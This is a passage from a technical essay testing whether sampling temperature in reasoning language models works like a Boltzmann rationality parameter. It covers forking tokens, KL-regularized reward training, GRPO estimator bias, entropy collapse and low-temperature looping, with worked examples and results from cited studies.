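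Cooling from τ = 1 to τ = 0.5 raises the model's log-odds of yes, the correct answer, from −0.58 to +2.87. A Boltzmann chooser's log-odds would double to −1.16, making it right only 24% of the time. Heating causes a somewhat smaller departure from Boltzmann choice in the other direction. At τ = 2, the model is right 2% of the time, compared with 43% for a Boltzmann chooser.

This comes from adding up many paths, not from normalization. Each step has the same two probabilities whatever came before it, so the normalizers are the same for every path and cancel when two paths are compared. The path without a slip is the most likely one at every temperature, and halving the temperature squares its odds against any other path. But 1,048,575 paths have at least one slip, and at τ = 1 their probabilities add up to 64%. Lowering the temperature makes each of them less likely relative to the path without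 a slip, so their total falls sharply.

If each of those paths led to a different wrong answer, the final answers would follow the Boltzmann rule exactly. The flawless path's answer would be the most likely, at 36%, and lowering the temperature would raise its probability to 95%. The same reasoning could therefore fit the proxy claim when a question has a numerical answer and contradict it when the question is rephrased as yes-or-no.

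*Towards an Understanding of Stepwise Inference in Transformers* (2024) reports a small experiment with a similar structure. A model had to find a route between two points in an artificial network, and a route was valid only if every step followed a real connection and the last one reached the goal. The experimenters fixed the start and the goal and prompted the model 3,000 times, at temperatures from 0 to 3. At lower temperatures it produced fewer different routes, but more of them were valid. This is consistent with errors compounding across steps, although the task involves little of the strategic choice that makes lowering the temperature risky.

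### Forking tokens

In real reasoning, some steps are much more uncertain than others. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured the entropy of each token choice in more than a million tokens that the reasoning model Qwen3-8B wrote at τ = 1 about problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. For about half of the tokens, the entropy was below 0.01, meaning that one option had nearly all the probability. Another 20% had an entropy above 0.672, close to the 0.693 of a fair coin flip. These high-entropy tokens were often words that connect one part of an argument to the next, such as "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose", while the tokens with the lowest entropy were often the ends of words or pieces of formulas.

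Tokens where the model is uncertain are called forking tokens, because the choice of token can change the course of the reasoning. Lowering τ affects forking tokens and routine tokens differently. If a routine token goes wrong one time in a thousand at τ = 1, it goes wrong about one time in a million at τ = 1/2, which helps over thousands of tokens. The same change turns a 60/40 split at a forking token into 69/31, so the model more often takes the direction it already favored, which helps only if that direction is a good one.

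Suppose a model starts with a shortcut 60% of the time and a careful method 40% of the time. The shortcut gives the correct answer 30% of the time, and the careful method does so 95% of the time. Only one wrong answer is possible.

| τ | Model is correct | Boltzmann chooser with the same odds at τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58% | 53% |
| 1 | 56% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 62% |
| 0.25 | 19% | 72% |
| close to 0 | 0% | 100% |

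The model favors the correct answer at τ = 1 but stops giving it as the temperature falls. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026) measured temperature profiles and found that curves that start at zero and peak at a positive temperature are common in practice too.

An early fork can also cancel out most of the benefit of cooling. In the example from Ji and colleagues where a model plans or guesses before it answers 2 + 2, cooling to τ = 0.25 makes guesses more accurate but also makes the model plan much less often. The probability of answering 4 therefore rises only from 71% to 74%, whereas a Boltzmann chooser at the same temperature would reach 97%.

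Wang and colleagues tested what forks do in a real model by sampling them at a separate temperature. At each step they computed the entropy of the next-token distribution, then used one temperature if it was above 0.672 and another if it was below. They varied one temperature while holding the other at 1, and scored Qwen3-8B on the AIME problems from 2024 and 2025.

Lowering the temperature at the forks reduced scores much more than lowering it at all the other tokens. The model did substantially better with a higher temperature at the forks than at the routine tokens, where a higher temperature could turn its output into nonsense. A moderate increase at the forks alone improved scores.

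Cooling routine tokens has little effect because they are already almost certain. That explains only part of the asymmetry. Cooling the forks, where the model has real choices to make, lowered the scores. If a lower temperature made the model more rational, it should have helped most there. The experiment covers one model and 60 competition problems, so the size of the effect could easily differ with other models or problems.

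High entropy is also an imperfect sign of a fork. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that most tokens that plan the reasoning had high entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens were planning tokens, and most of the rest only varied the phrasing. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a model that is uncertain whether to write "company" or "company's". It identifies forks by swapping in another token, sampling several continuations and checking whether anything important changes. In the sum over paths, a choice between two phrasings changes the path but not the answer probabilities, so raising the temperature at such tokens makes the text more varied without making the model's choice of answer noisier.

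Researchers also disagree about where the important forks are. *Let it Calm* (2025) argues that exploration is most valuable in the first tokens. *Training Large Language Models To Reason In Parallel With Global Forking Tokens* (2025) places the forks that lead to different correct solutions deep in the reasoning.

An experiment by Al-Khalili, Hakim and colleagues (2026) in *Fork-Think with Confidence* supports the second view, at least for voting. They decoded the first 2,048 tokens greedily, found the position where the model was least confident, sampled 32 continuations from there and took a vote. Qwen3-8B solved 81.8% of the AIME 2024 problems this way, compared with 80.1% when all 32 samples started from the beginning. With two other models and two other tests, the methods also mostly scored within a few points of each other, and each was sometimes ahead, so randomness before the least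 certain token was mostly unnecessary for these models.

Removing randomness from the whole path does more harm. With greedy decoding throughout, Phi-4-reasoning-plus answered 31.3% of the science questions in GPQA correctly, against 53.9% for a single sampled path at the recommended settings. The greedy runs also used about twice as many tokens. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports that reasoning models are more likely to get stuck in loops at low temperatures, repeating nearly the same thoughts, which would fit these results. A looping path may never reach an answer, whereas a Boltzmann chooser always picks one of its options.

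### Self-correction

Temperature hardly affects some other models. In Al-Khalili and colleagues' tests, an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved 80.0% of the AIME 2024 problems with both greedy decoding and ordinary sampling. Accuracy on individual questions can rise or fall without changing the benchmark average, but self-correction can make temperature unimportant even on a single question.

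Suppose a model drafts an answer, checks it and starts again whenever it is wrong. The check is so reliable that moderate changes in temperature don't affect it. The first draft is right 60% of the time at τ = 2, 70% at τ = 1 and 84% at τ = 1/2, but the final answer is right every time. Temperature changes only the average number of drafts, which is 1.65 at τ = 2 and 1.18 at τ = 1/2. An observer who sees only the final answers would conclude that β is very large at all three temperatures.

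The same pattern of answers can arise without any correction. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports a test of a small DeepSeek-R1 model on ProsQA, a set of logic questions. The experimenters sampled three answers to each of 60 questions at τ = 0.6. All three answers agreed on 93% of the questions, and accuracy was 97.2%, comparable to greedy decoding. The experimenters take the agreement as support for their view that the model commits to an answer long before it finishes writing its reasoning.

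The agreement is weak evidence for that, though. A model that erred at random on 2.8% of its answers, regardless of the question, would get all three right about 92% of the time. High accuracy is enough to explain the consistency, whether that accuracy comes from early commitment, self-correction or easy questions.

### Could an "effective β" save the proxy?

A defender of the proxy claim could give up the formula β = c/τ and fit a separate β at each temperature. For two answers with different utilities, this always works:

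effective β = log [P(a)/P(b)] / (U(a) − U(b))

The utility gap is the same at every temperature, so it cancels when one compares two temperatures on the same question. If β is proportional to 1/τ, halving the temperature must double the effective β. The examples give very different results:

| Example | Effective β at τ = 1/2, divided by its value at τ = 1 |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann chooser with β = c/τ | 2 |
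| First token picks A or B | 2 |
| Plan or guess | 1.1 |
| Shortcut or careful method | −1.4 |
| First token picks one of seven paths | −2.4 |
| Twenty small steps | −4.9 |

A negative ratio means that the favored answer has changed. If utility is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the model with 20 small steps has an effective β of −0.58 at τ = 1 and +2.87 at τ = 1/2. Taken literally, these values mean that the model prefers wrong answers at τ = 1 and correct ones at τ = 1/2. But its underlying skill at each step is the same at both temperatures, so the change of sign is not evidence about what it values. No finite β fits the self-correcting model, whose answers never vary.

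An effective β makes a prediction when there are three or more answers and the analyst has fixed their utilities in advance, because one number must then fit several odds at once. For example, suppose the utilities are 2, 1 and 0 and the model picks the options 70%, 20% and 10% of the time. The odds between the first two options imply β = 1.25 and the odds between the last two imply β = 0.69, so no single β fits at that temperature or any other.

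An effective β might also carry over between similar questions at the same temperature. An analyst could test this by fitting β on half of a set of questions and using it to predict the choices on the other half. If the predictions were accurate, β would be a useful summary of how noisy the model's choices are under those settings. That result would not justify predictions for a new temperature, or for a prompt that changes the reasoning paths, such as one that makes the model list its options before reasoning. Someone who always runs a model at τ = 0.7 could use the fitted β, but would have to measure it again after a change to 0.35, because it might have doubled, stayed the same or changed sign.

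## The Boltzmann parameter set by reward training

Reinforcement learning gives a reason why a model's answers should follow a Boltzmann rule, whereas fitting a separate β at each temperature only describes the answers. Under a common training objective, the ideal trained model picks final answers by a Boltzmann rule, weighted by how often it gave each answer before training. The developer sets β by choosing the training objective, and changing the decoding temperature afterwards does not rescale it.

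### A penalty for drifting

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes texts, a grader gives each text y a reward r(y), and training makes high-reward texts more likely. For a mathematics problem, the reward might be 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Many recipes also subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the same model before this stage of training. The objective is then to maximize

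average reward − κ × KL(p ‖ p_ref)

Here p is the model in training, p_ref is the reference model, and κ is the weight of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p ‖ p_ref) is the average of log [p(y)/p_ref(y)] over the texts that p writes. (Many papers write β for this weight, which is confusing because it works like a temperature and not like an inverse temperature.)

To find the best possible p, define a new distribution:

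p_κ(y) = p_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/κ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for the reward gives r(y) = κ log [p_κ(y)/p_ref(y)] + κ log Z. Putting that into the objective turns it into

κ log Z − κ × KL(p ‖ p_κ)

The first term doesn't depend on p. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when p equals p_κ. The optimum is therefore p_κ, which is the reference probability of each text times exp(reward/κ), normalized once.

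Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read this as Bayesian updating. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/κ) is the strength of the evidence, and the optimum is the posterior. With κ = 1/2, if one text earns one more unit of reward than another, its odds relative to the other are multiplied by e² ≈ 7.4, as if evidence had favored it by that ratio. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to work in control theory by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, and notes that Ziebart derived the case of a uniform reference in 2010. In that case, p_κ is exactly the Boltzmann rule with reward as the utility and β = 1/κ.

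### From complete texts to final answers

Suppose that the reward depends only on the final answer a, so that every reasoning path ending in a earns the same reward R(a). Summing p_κ over those paths gives

P_κ(a) = P_ref(a) × exp(R(a)/κ) / Z

The log-odds between two answers at τ = 1 are then

log [P_κ(a)/P_κ(b)] = log [P_ref(a)/P_ref(b)] + (R(a) − R(b))/κ

The Boltzmann rule still holds after summing over the paths to each answer, because reward training multiplies the probability of every path to the same answer by the same factor. Those paths therefore keep their relative probabilities. Changing the temperature, by contrast, can break the rule when paths are summed. Splitting an answer into ten wordings divides its reference probability among them without changing the total.

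This is the best theoretical case for a real β in a reasoning model. Anyone with access to both the reference model and the trained model could test it by sampling answers. Training should shift the log-odds between any two answers by the difference in their rewards divided by κ, with the same κ for every pair and every question. Two wrong answers that both earn zero should therefore keep the same relative odds they had before training.

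The result concerns the reward used in training, which may have little to do with the model's choices in other settings. For example, a β that separates right from wrong answers in mathematics doesn't predict how the model would choose between two investments. The result also assumes that the reward depends only on the answer, which is often untrue. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a recipe for training a model on science and mathematics problems, multiplies an accuracy reward by a format reward. If the reward varies between reasoning paths to the same answer, the factor exp(R(a)/κ) becomes the average of exp(r/κ) over the reference model's paths to that answer.

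### Why cooling does not rescale κ

Decoding temperature does not control this β. If it did, sampling at τ = 1/2 would have the same effect as training with half the κ, but the two effects can differ greatly. Suppose the reference model starts a problem with a quick method 80% of the time and a slow method 20% of the time. The quick method gives the correct answer 10% of the time and the slow one 60%, so the model is right 20% of the time overall. There is only one possible wrong answer, and the reward is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the wrong one.

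| Model and sampling | Uses the slow method | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model, τ = 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Trained with κ = 1, τ = 1 | 30.2% | 40.5% |
| Trained with κ = 1/2, τ = 1 | 42.4% | 64.9% |
| Trained with κ = 1, power distribution with α = 2 | 16.6% | 22.7% |
| Trained with κ = 1, τ = 1/2 | 15.8% | 21.9% |

Halving κ raises accuracy from 40.5% to 64.9%. Halving τ instead lowers it to 21.9%, which undoes nearly all of the training.

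Most of the loss in accuracy comes from squaring the reference probabilities. Squaring the probability of a text under the trained model gives p_ref(y)² × exp(2r(y)/κ). Training with half the κ would produce the same second factor but leave the first at p_ref(y). Even squaring the odds between the final answers directly would lower accuracy to 31.6%, because the reference odds of 1 to 4 against the correct answer become 1 to 16. If the trained model already favors the correct answer, sharpening raises accuracy, but by a different amount than halving κ would. Starting from the model trained with κ = 1/2, squaring the answer odds gives 77.3% accuracy, whereas halving κ again gives 93.2%. The two operations agree only if the reference model gives both answers equal probability.

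Tempering each token adds a second error. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, give the optimum one token at a time. The probability of a candidate token v is proportional to

p_ref(v | earlier tokens) × exp(V_κ(v)/κ)

V_κ(v) = κ × log [average of exp(r/κ) over the reference model's continuations after v]

V_κ is a kind of expected future reward that depends on κ. When κ is large, it is close to the average reward that follows the token. As κ falls, it approaches the highest reward that any continuation can earn. Sampling at τ = 1/2 doubles V_κ(v)/κ, but V_κ(v) is still the value for the original κ.

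The error is small in the example above, but it can be large when κ is small. Suppose that the reference model always succeeds after one token and succeeds 10% of the time after another. Training with κ = 1/4 multiplies the odds of the first token over the second by 8.6, and training with κ = 1/8 multiplies them by 10.0. The factor hardly grows because training also improves what follows the second token. With κ = 1/8, the model succeeds 99.7% of the time after that token, so avoiding it gains little. Tempering the κ = 1/4 model at τ = 1/2 instead squares the factor of 8.6, giving 74.

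There are better ways to change κ after training. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, prove that the optimum for κ/λ is the reference model times the ratio of trained to reference probabilities, raised to the power λ. Computing this exactly would require a sum over all possible texts, so they apply it at each token by combining the two models' logits:

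λ × (trained logit) − (λ − 1) × (reference logit)

With λ = 2, this is twice the trained logit minus the reference logit, whereas sampling at τ = 1/2 uses twice the trained logit without the subtraction. In the example, the subtraction brings accuracy to 65.1%, close to the 64.9% that retraining would give. The remaining difference comes from the old future values. Liu and colleagues found that the combined model behaves much like a retrained one. Running two models doubles the time and memory needed, and with λ = 10 the text began to lose coherence. Zhou and colleagues avoid the problem of old values by training a network to predict the whole distribution of rewards that the reference model would go on to receive, from which they can calculate the right values for any κ.

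### Training stops short of the optimum

All of this assumes that training reaches p_κ. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, derives the same optimum for rewards from automatic checkers, but cautions that practical algorithms optimize approximations to the objective and may not reach that optimum.

When κ is small, the objective only slightly penalizes a model for differing from the optimal distribution p_κ. A model p scores κ × KL(p ‖ p_κ) below the optimum, a standard result that *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) restates. Suppose p_κ spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 correct reasoning paths. A model that always writes the same one of these paths loses κ × log 1,000, which is only 0.007 units of reward at κ = 0.001. Two models with nearly the same score can therefore have very different distributions.

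Sometimes the algorithm isn't even aiming at p_κ. GRPO, a popular algorithm for training reasoning models, samples several answers to each question and rewards each one relative to the others. It estimates the KL penalty from the same samples. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, show that the usual way of doing this gives biased gradients, because it ignores the fact that changing the model also changes which texts it samples. For a one-token answer, the resulting gradient is that of the reversed divergence, KL(p_ref ‖ p). The optimum under that penalty is

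p(a) = κ × p_ref(a) / (m − r(a))

where m is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. This isn't exponential in the reward. If the reference model is right 20% of the time and κ = 0.1, the intended optimum is right 99.98% of the time and this one 92%. With another common estimator in the same place, the gradient of the penalty averages to zero, so κ has no systematic effect at all. Shah and colleagues trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on mathematics problems and found that unbiased gradients led to better results, both on mathematics and on science questions outside the training data.

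GRPO also divides rewards by their standard deviation among the answers to the same question. For a reward of 0 or 1, the standard deviation is 0.5 when the model is right half the time and about 0.1 when it is right 1% of the time. The reward therefore has five times as much weight relative to the penalty on the harder question. Even with an unbiased penalty, β would vary from question to question and change as the model improved.

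Some failures are too large to be explained by a wrong value of β. Zhou and colleagues tested several training methods on an artificial task in which the model must choose the right one of d paths leading out from a center. After ordinary pretraining, the model picks the first step at random and succeeds one time in d. The optimum for any finite κ would beat that rate, but REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method, never did. Their own method came close to perfect accuracy.

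### Recipes without a penalty

Several recent recipes drop the KL term. *DAPO* (2025), an openly published training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, omits it on the grounds that a model learning to write long reasoning has to move far from where it started. *Aryabhata 2* omits it because the trained and reference models did not both fit in the memory of two processors. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps the penalty, with a corrected estimate, but reports that different domains benefit from different strengths and that mathematics can do best with a weak penalty or none. A model trained with different strengths for different domains has no single κ from which to infer β.

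With κ = 0, the objective is average reward, which does not depend on the original model, as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. In the limit, β is infinite and an optimal model puts all its probability on texts with the highest reward, but the objective does not determine how that probability is divided among them. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyzes a mathematical model of training with an imperfect grader. In that model, the probability of a wrong answer approaches 0 or 1 without a penalty, while any positive κ leads to a stable value in between. A real model trained without a penalty stops before reaching either extreme, so its reliability depends on how long training lasted rather than on a number the developer chose.

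Training length can matter even with a penalty, because some developers periodically replace the reference model with the current one. If each stage reaches its optimum, i stages multiply the original probabilities by exp(i × r/κ), so β is i/κ. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses this equivalence to compare resets with a penalty that shrinks to κ/i. The resets performed better in practice, although the two methods should have the same optimum. This is further evidence that the optimum alone doesn't determine how a trained model behaves.

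### Less randomness for temperature to act on

Reinforcement learning often makes a model's token choices less random. *DAPO* reports that in early runs with standard algorithms, entropy fell quickly, until the model's answers to some questions were nearly identical. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) describes this as a consistent finding for methods like GRPO.

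According to *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026), rewarding a token that is already likely concentrates the distribution, whereas rewarding an unlikely token spreads it out. A model that is often right mostly earns reward for likely tokens, so its entropy falls. Limits on the size of each update can add to the fall. In an example from *DAPO*, a standard limit of 20% lets a token with probability 0.01 rise only to 0.012 in one update, but places no effective limit on a token that starts at 0.9. Petrenko and colleagues also found that rounding errors in 16-bit arithmetic lower entropy.

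Some of the loss is expected at the KL-regularized optimum, since a model that stops making mistakes has fewer options left. But the optimum preserves the relative probabilities of different paths to the same answer, so a model that no longer uses most of its correct methods has moved away from it. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) points out that average token entropy can't distinguish these two kinds of loss, because a fall may reflect fewer errors, less varied phrasing or the loss of valid solutions.

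Decoding temperature has less effect when entropy is lower. Lowering τ from 1 to 1/2 shifts a 60/40 split by 9 percentage points, but a 99/1 split by only 1. Wang and colleagues followed a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model through training and found that most of the change in entropy occurred at forking tokens. Over 86% of the positions in the top fifth by entropy were the same before and after training.

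How much entropy a model loses depends on the training recipe. *No Free Lunch* (2025) cites a formula that Cui and colleagues fitted to training runs, in which performance rises as entropy falls, which suggests a trade-off between the two. Petrenko and colleagues found that runs which kept entropy higher throughout training ended with better accuracy, so the trade-off isn't a general law. According to *STARE* (2026), sampling at a higher temperature during training only delays the collapse in entropy. Raising the upper limit on updates from 20% to 28%, as in *DAPO*, worked better and kept the model's answers more diverse. Two models trained on the same problems with the same rewards can therefore respond differently to the same change in τ.

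## Measured effects of temperature on reasoning models' answers

The most direct way to test the proxy claim is to ask a model the same question many times at each of many temperatures and count how often it answers correctly. The curve of accuracy against temperature is the question's temperature profile. Most experiments on temperature report only averages over many questions, which hide these profiles.

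### The two shapes of temperature profile

Orly and colleagues measured profiles for four small open models: GPT-OSS 20B from OpenAI, Mistral 7B Instruct, and the 8-billion and 0.6-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. They took questions from LiveCodeBench (programming problems), MATH-500, and Hi-ToM, a multiple-choice test about what characters in a story believe about each other's beliefs. For each model and question, they chose between 16 and 38 temperatures, the lowest 0.075 and the highest 4.2, and usually sampled 1,500 responses at each one.

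Nearly all the profiles had one of two shapes. One starts at certain success at τ = 0 and falls towards zero as the temperature rises. The other starts at zero, peaks at some positive temperature and then falls. Orly and colleagues did not sample at τ = 0. They inferred the starting points from the fact that greedy decoding always produces the same text, which is either right or wrong. Their curve-fitting method allowed only one peak per question, so the shapes are simple partly by assumption. However, they report that very few questions deviated from this pattern, mostly by no more than chance could explain.

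A Boltzmann chooser that values the correct answer most becomes certain to pick it as τ approaches 0, and picks it less often as τ rises. The second shape contradicts this because the model is certain to be wrong as τ approaches 0. The first shape fits this behavior only at low temperatures. With 15 options, as in Hi-ToM, the chooser would be right at least 1/15 of the time (6.7%) at any temperature. A language model's success rate can fall to nearly zero because sampling at very high temperatures produces text that names no option.

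A defender of the proxy claim could reply that on questions with the second shape, the model values a wrong answer most. A Boltzmann chooser's second choice can indeed peak at a positive temperature. But the second choice never becomes more likely than the first, so its probability can't exceed 50%. If a question has only one correct answer, a profile that starts at zero and climbs above 50% therefore contradicts the Boltzmann rule whatever the model values. (This limit does not apply to programming, where many different programs are correct and their probabilities add up.)

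Orly and colleagues describe a common group of questions that are good candidates for such a violation. The model gets them wrong at τ = 0 but has a fairly high chance of success just above it, as if a little randomness were enough to move it off one bad path. An early fork can produce this pattern, as in the earlier example of a shortcut and a careful method. Counting how many of these profiles pass 50% on the mathematics problems would test for the violation directly.

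The best temperature for a single attempt also differed greatly between models and tests:

| Model | LiveCodeBench | MATH-500 | Hi-ToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.125 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.425 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.05 |

The high values for Hi-ToM are partly due to selection. Orly and colleagues kept only questions that the model, in a first round, got right less than 30% of the time at its best temperature. This removed the questions it answered reliably at low temperatures. But the differences between the other two columns remain. If a lower temperature simply made a model better at picking correct answers, the best setting would be close to zero everywhere.

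The same temperature also affects some models much more than others. When τ rose from 1 to 2, accuracy on LiveCodeBench fell from 40.2% to 0.7% for GPT-OSS 20B, but only from 57.3% to 50.1% for Qwen3-8B.

These models mostly did not reason at length. On MATH-500 and Hi-ToM, Orly and colleagues turned off Qwen3's thinking mode and made GPT-OSS begin its response in the part reserved for the final answer. Mistral 7B Instruct is an ordinary chat model. The MATH-500 prompt did ask for step-by-step reasoning, with a limit of 4,096 tokens (2,048 for Qwen3-8B), while the limit on Hi-ToM was 1,000 tokens or fewer. The description of these settings does not cover LiveCodeBench. The profiles are therefore good evidence about models that write short solutions, but weaker evidence about models that reason for tens of thousands of tokens.

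### Loops at low temperature

Models that do reason at length can fall into the loops mentioned earlier. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open reasoning models on AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. It sampled 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, and counted a response as looping if the same 30-gram (a run of 30 units of text) appeared at least 20 times.

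Every model looped at low temperatures and looped less as the temperature rose. Smaller models looped more often. At low temperature, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on R1's reasoning) looped in 76% of its responses, and the 32-billion-parameter version looped in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in 4%.

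A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop no more than the teacher. Pipis and colleagues therefore attribute the extra looping to errors in learning, and propose two ways these errors cause loops. In the first, the step that makes progress is hard to learn, while a step that repeats something is easy. Suppose the teacher makes progress 70% of the time and goes back 30% of the time. The student learns when to go back, but can't tell the right next step from four wrong ones. Its best strategy in training is to divide the 70% evenly among those five steps, which gives each 14% and makes going back, at 30%, the most likely single option.

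| τ | Teacher takes the right step | Student takes the right step | Student goes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 14% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 10% | 48% |
| 0.25 | 97% | 4% | 81% |
| close to 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Lowering the temperature makes the teacher more reliable but traps the student in loops, because the student's 70% is divided among five tokens, each less likely than the 30% option. This is the same problem as with duplicate options. Pipis and colleagues used the same 70/30 split to train small models on an artificial task with five paths leading out from a center, and the models looped at low temperatures.

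The example also shows why raising the temperature only partly solves the problem. If every wrong step leads back to the same point, the student needs about seven attempts to get past it at τ = 1, while the teacher needs 1.4. In the AIME tests, the students' responses were still longer than the teacher's at high temperatures, where looping had largely disappeared.

The second mechanism can cause repetition even when no step is hard. When several next steps are about equally good, small errors in training make one of them slightly more probable, and the bias is similar each time the model returns to a similar point. Greedy decoding then picks the same step every time. On one AIME problem about numbers divisible by 22, OpenThinker3-1.5B repeatedly made the same mistake, reached a contradiction and started again. Pipis and colleagues add that repetition reinforces itself, because the more often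 a model has repeated a passage, the higher the probability it assigns to continuing it.

The paper's evidence for the first mechanism in a real model includes one comparison. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B got stuck on another AIME problem, restating a fact about how the problem forms its two-letter words. QwQ-32B, also with greedy decoding, was given the text from just before the final loop and continued without getting stuck. Low temperature alone was therefore not enough to cause the loop. Both mechanisms are easiest to verify in artificial tasks, though, and the paper cautions that these don't capture everything about real reasoning.

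More recent figures come from models that operators have compressed to run faster. Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues (2026), in *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models*, studied versions of Qwen3 that store each weight in 2 bits instead of 16, with a limit of 32,000 tokens per response. Their results on MATH-500 were:

| 2-bit model | τ | Correct | Looped | Reached the token limit | Average length (tokens) |
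|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 60.6% | 28.8% | 26.2% | 10,248 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 65.0% | 18.0% | 13.2% | 7,325 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 16.0% | 94.6% | 98.0% | 30,140 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.6 | 17.2% | 90.2% | 93.4% | 28,814 |

At 16 bits and τ = 0.6, the two models scored 93.0% and 92.4%. After compression, a higher temperature reduced looping substantially in the larger model but hardly at all in the smaller one. Each figure comes from a single run. A loop here is a 20-gram that appears four times within 1,024 tokens, which is a looser definition than the AIME study's, so the rates in the two papers are not comparable.

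Pipis and colleagues note that most providers advise running reasoning models at temperatures high enough to avoid loops. *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (Salah and Muneer, 2026) reports that DeepSeek recommends 0.5 to 0.7 for R1 to prevent endless repetition. Qwen's developers recommend 0.6. Under the proxy claim, following this advice would make the models less rational than they could be.

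### Missing answers

A response that loops until it reaches the token limit often contains no final answer. The analyst must then either count it as wrong or leave it out, and the choice can reverse the conclusion about β. Suppose a model gives the following responses to a question with one wrong answer, and the correct answer is worth one more unit of utility:

| τ | Correct | Wrong | No answer | β if no answer counts as wrong | β if the analyst leaves it out |
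|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 35% | 5% | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| 0.2 | 50% | 10% | 40% | 0 | 1.61 |

Lowering the temperature makes the model's choices appear completely random under the first method and triples β under the second. Neither result describes the model well, because the choice rule doesn't include failing to finish as an option.

Leaving out unfinished responses also changes the mix of questions in the data. Pipis and colleagues compared the easiest and hardest thirds of the AIME problems for each model. At τ = 0, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 13% of its responses to the easy problems and 51% of those to the hard ones. If no looping response contains an answer, dropping them leaves 87% of the easy data but only 49% of the hard data. At τ = 1, loops are rare, so nearly all the data would remain. Part of any rise in accuracy at low temperatures would then come from the larger share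 of easy questions.

Alimaskina and colleagues separate loops that begin before the model has a usable answer from loops that begin after, when it keeps checking or restating its solution. Their detector stops a looping response and takes the earlier answer if there is one. Otherwise, it starts again with the 16-bit model. This raised the 2-bit Qwen3-8B's score on MATH-500 from 17.2% to 74.2%, which shows that a low score can come mainly from not finishing. The gain doesn't measure how often the 2-bit model had found the right answer, because much of it must come from the 16-bit model's help.

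The token limit can affect measured accuracy. On GPQA, raising it from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens improved the accuracy of the 16-bit Qwen3-32B, while the 2-bit version wrote much more without becoming more accurate. Comparing two temperatures under a short limit can therefore mix temperature's effect on choices with its effect on length.

### Why average accuracy barely moves

The best-known evidence that temperature hardly matters in practice is *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, by Renze and Guven (2024). According to Salah and Muneer, the study tested nine models on multiple-choice problems with five prompting techniques and found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between temperatures from 0 to 1. These were standard models without extended reasoning. Some later tests had similar results, including the test of a distilled DeepSeek-R1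 model on AIME problems mentioned earlier.

Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on LiveCodeBench is also nearly flat over this range. But Orly and colleagues report how often the model solved each problem at least once in several attempts, which reveals much more. The chance that two attempts at a problem disagree, with one right and one wrong, is twice the gain in success from allowing a second attempt. Their figures therefore give a measure of consistency as well:

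| τ | Correct on one attempt | Two attempts disagree | Solved at least once in 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 58.5% | 6.0% | 75.4% |
| 0.5 | 58.0% | 11.8% | 91.5% |
| 1 | 57.3% | 14.0% | 95.5% |
| 1.5 | 56.3% | 15.0% | 94.8% |
| 2 | 50.1% | 20.0% | 91.3% |

Between τ = 0.1 and τ = 1, accuracy fell by only 1.2 percentage points, but disagreement more than doubled. The share of problems solved at least once rose by 20 points. No problem can contribute more than its own share to that rise, so at least a fifth of the problems became more likely to be solved at the higher temperature. Since average accuracy nevertheless fell slightly, the model must have become less reliable on others, by a little more in total. (The percentages exclude problems that the model almost never solved at any temperature.)

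Temperature clearly changes this model's answers, but the changes nearly cancel in the average. The average therefore can't test the proxy claim, because a Boltzmann chooser that preferred the correct answer on some questions and a wrong answer on others would also gain accuracy on some and lose it on others as its temperature fell. Only the profiles of individual questions can distinguish the model from such a chooser.

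The cancellation also explains why operators can usually use a single fixed temperature. Orly and colleagues calculated the best way to divide a fixed number of attempts among temperatures, and found that it rarely beat a single well-chosen temperature by much. But the best single temperature depends on the number of attempts. For Mistral 7B on LiveCodeBench, it was 0.3 for one attempt, 0.8 for 16 and 1.0 for 1,024. Variety is more useful with more attempts because only one has to succeed.

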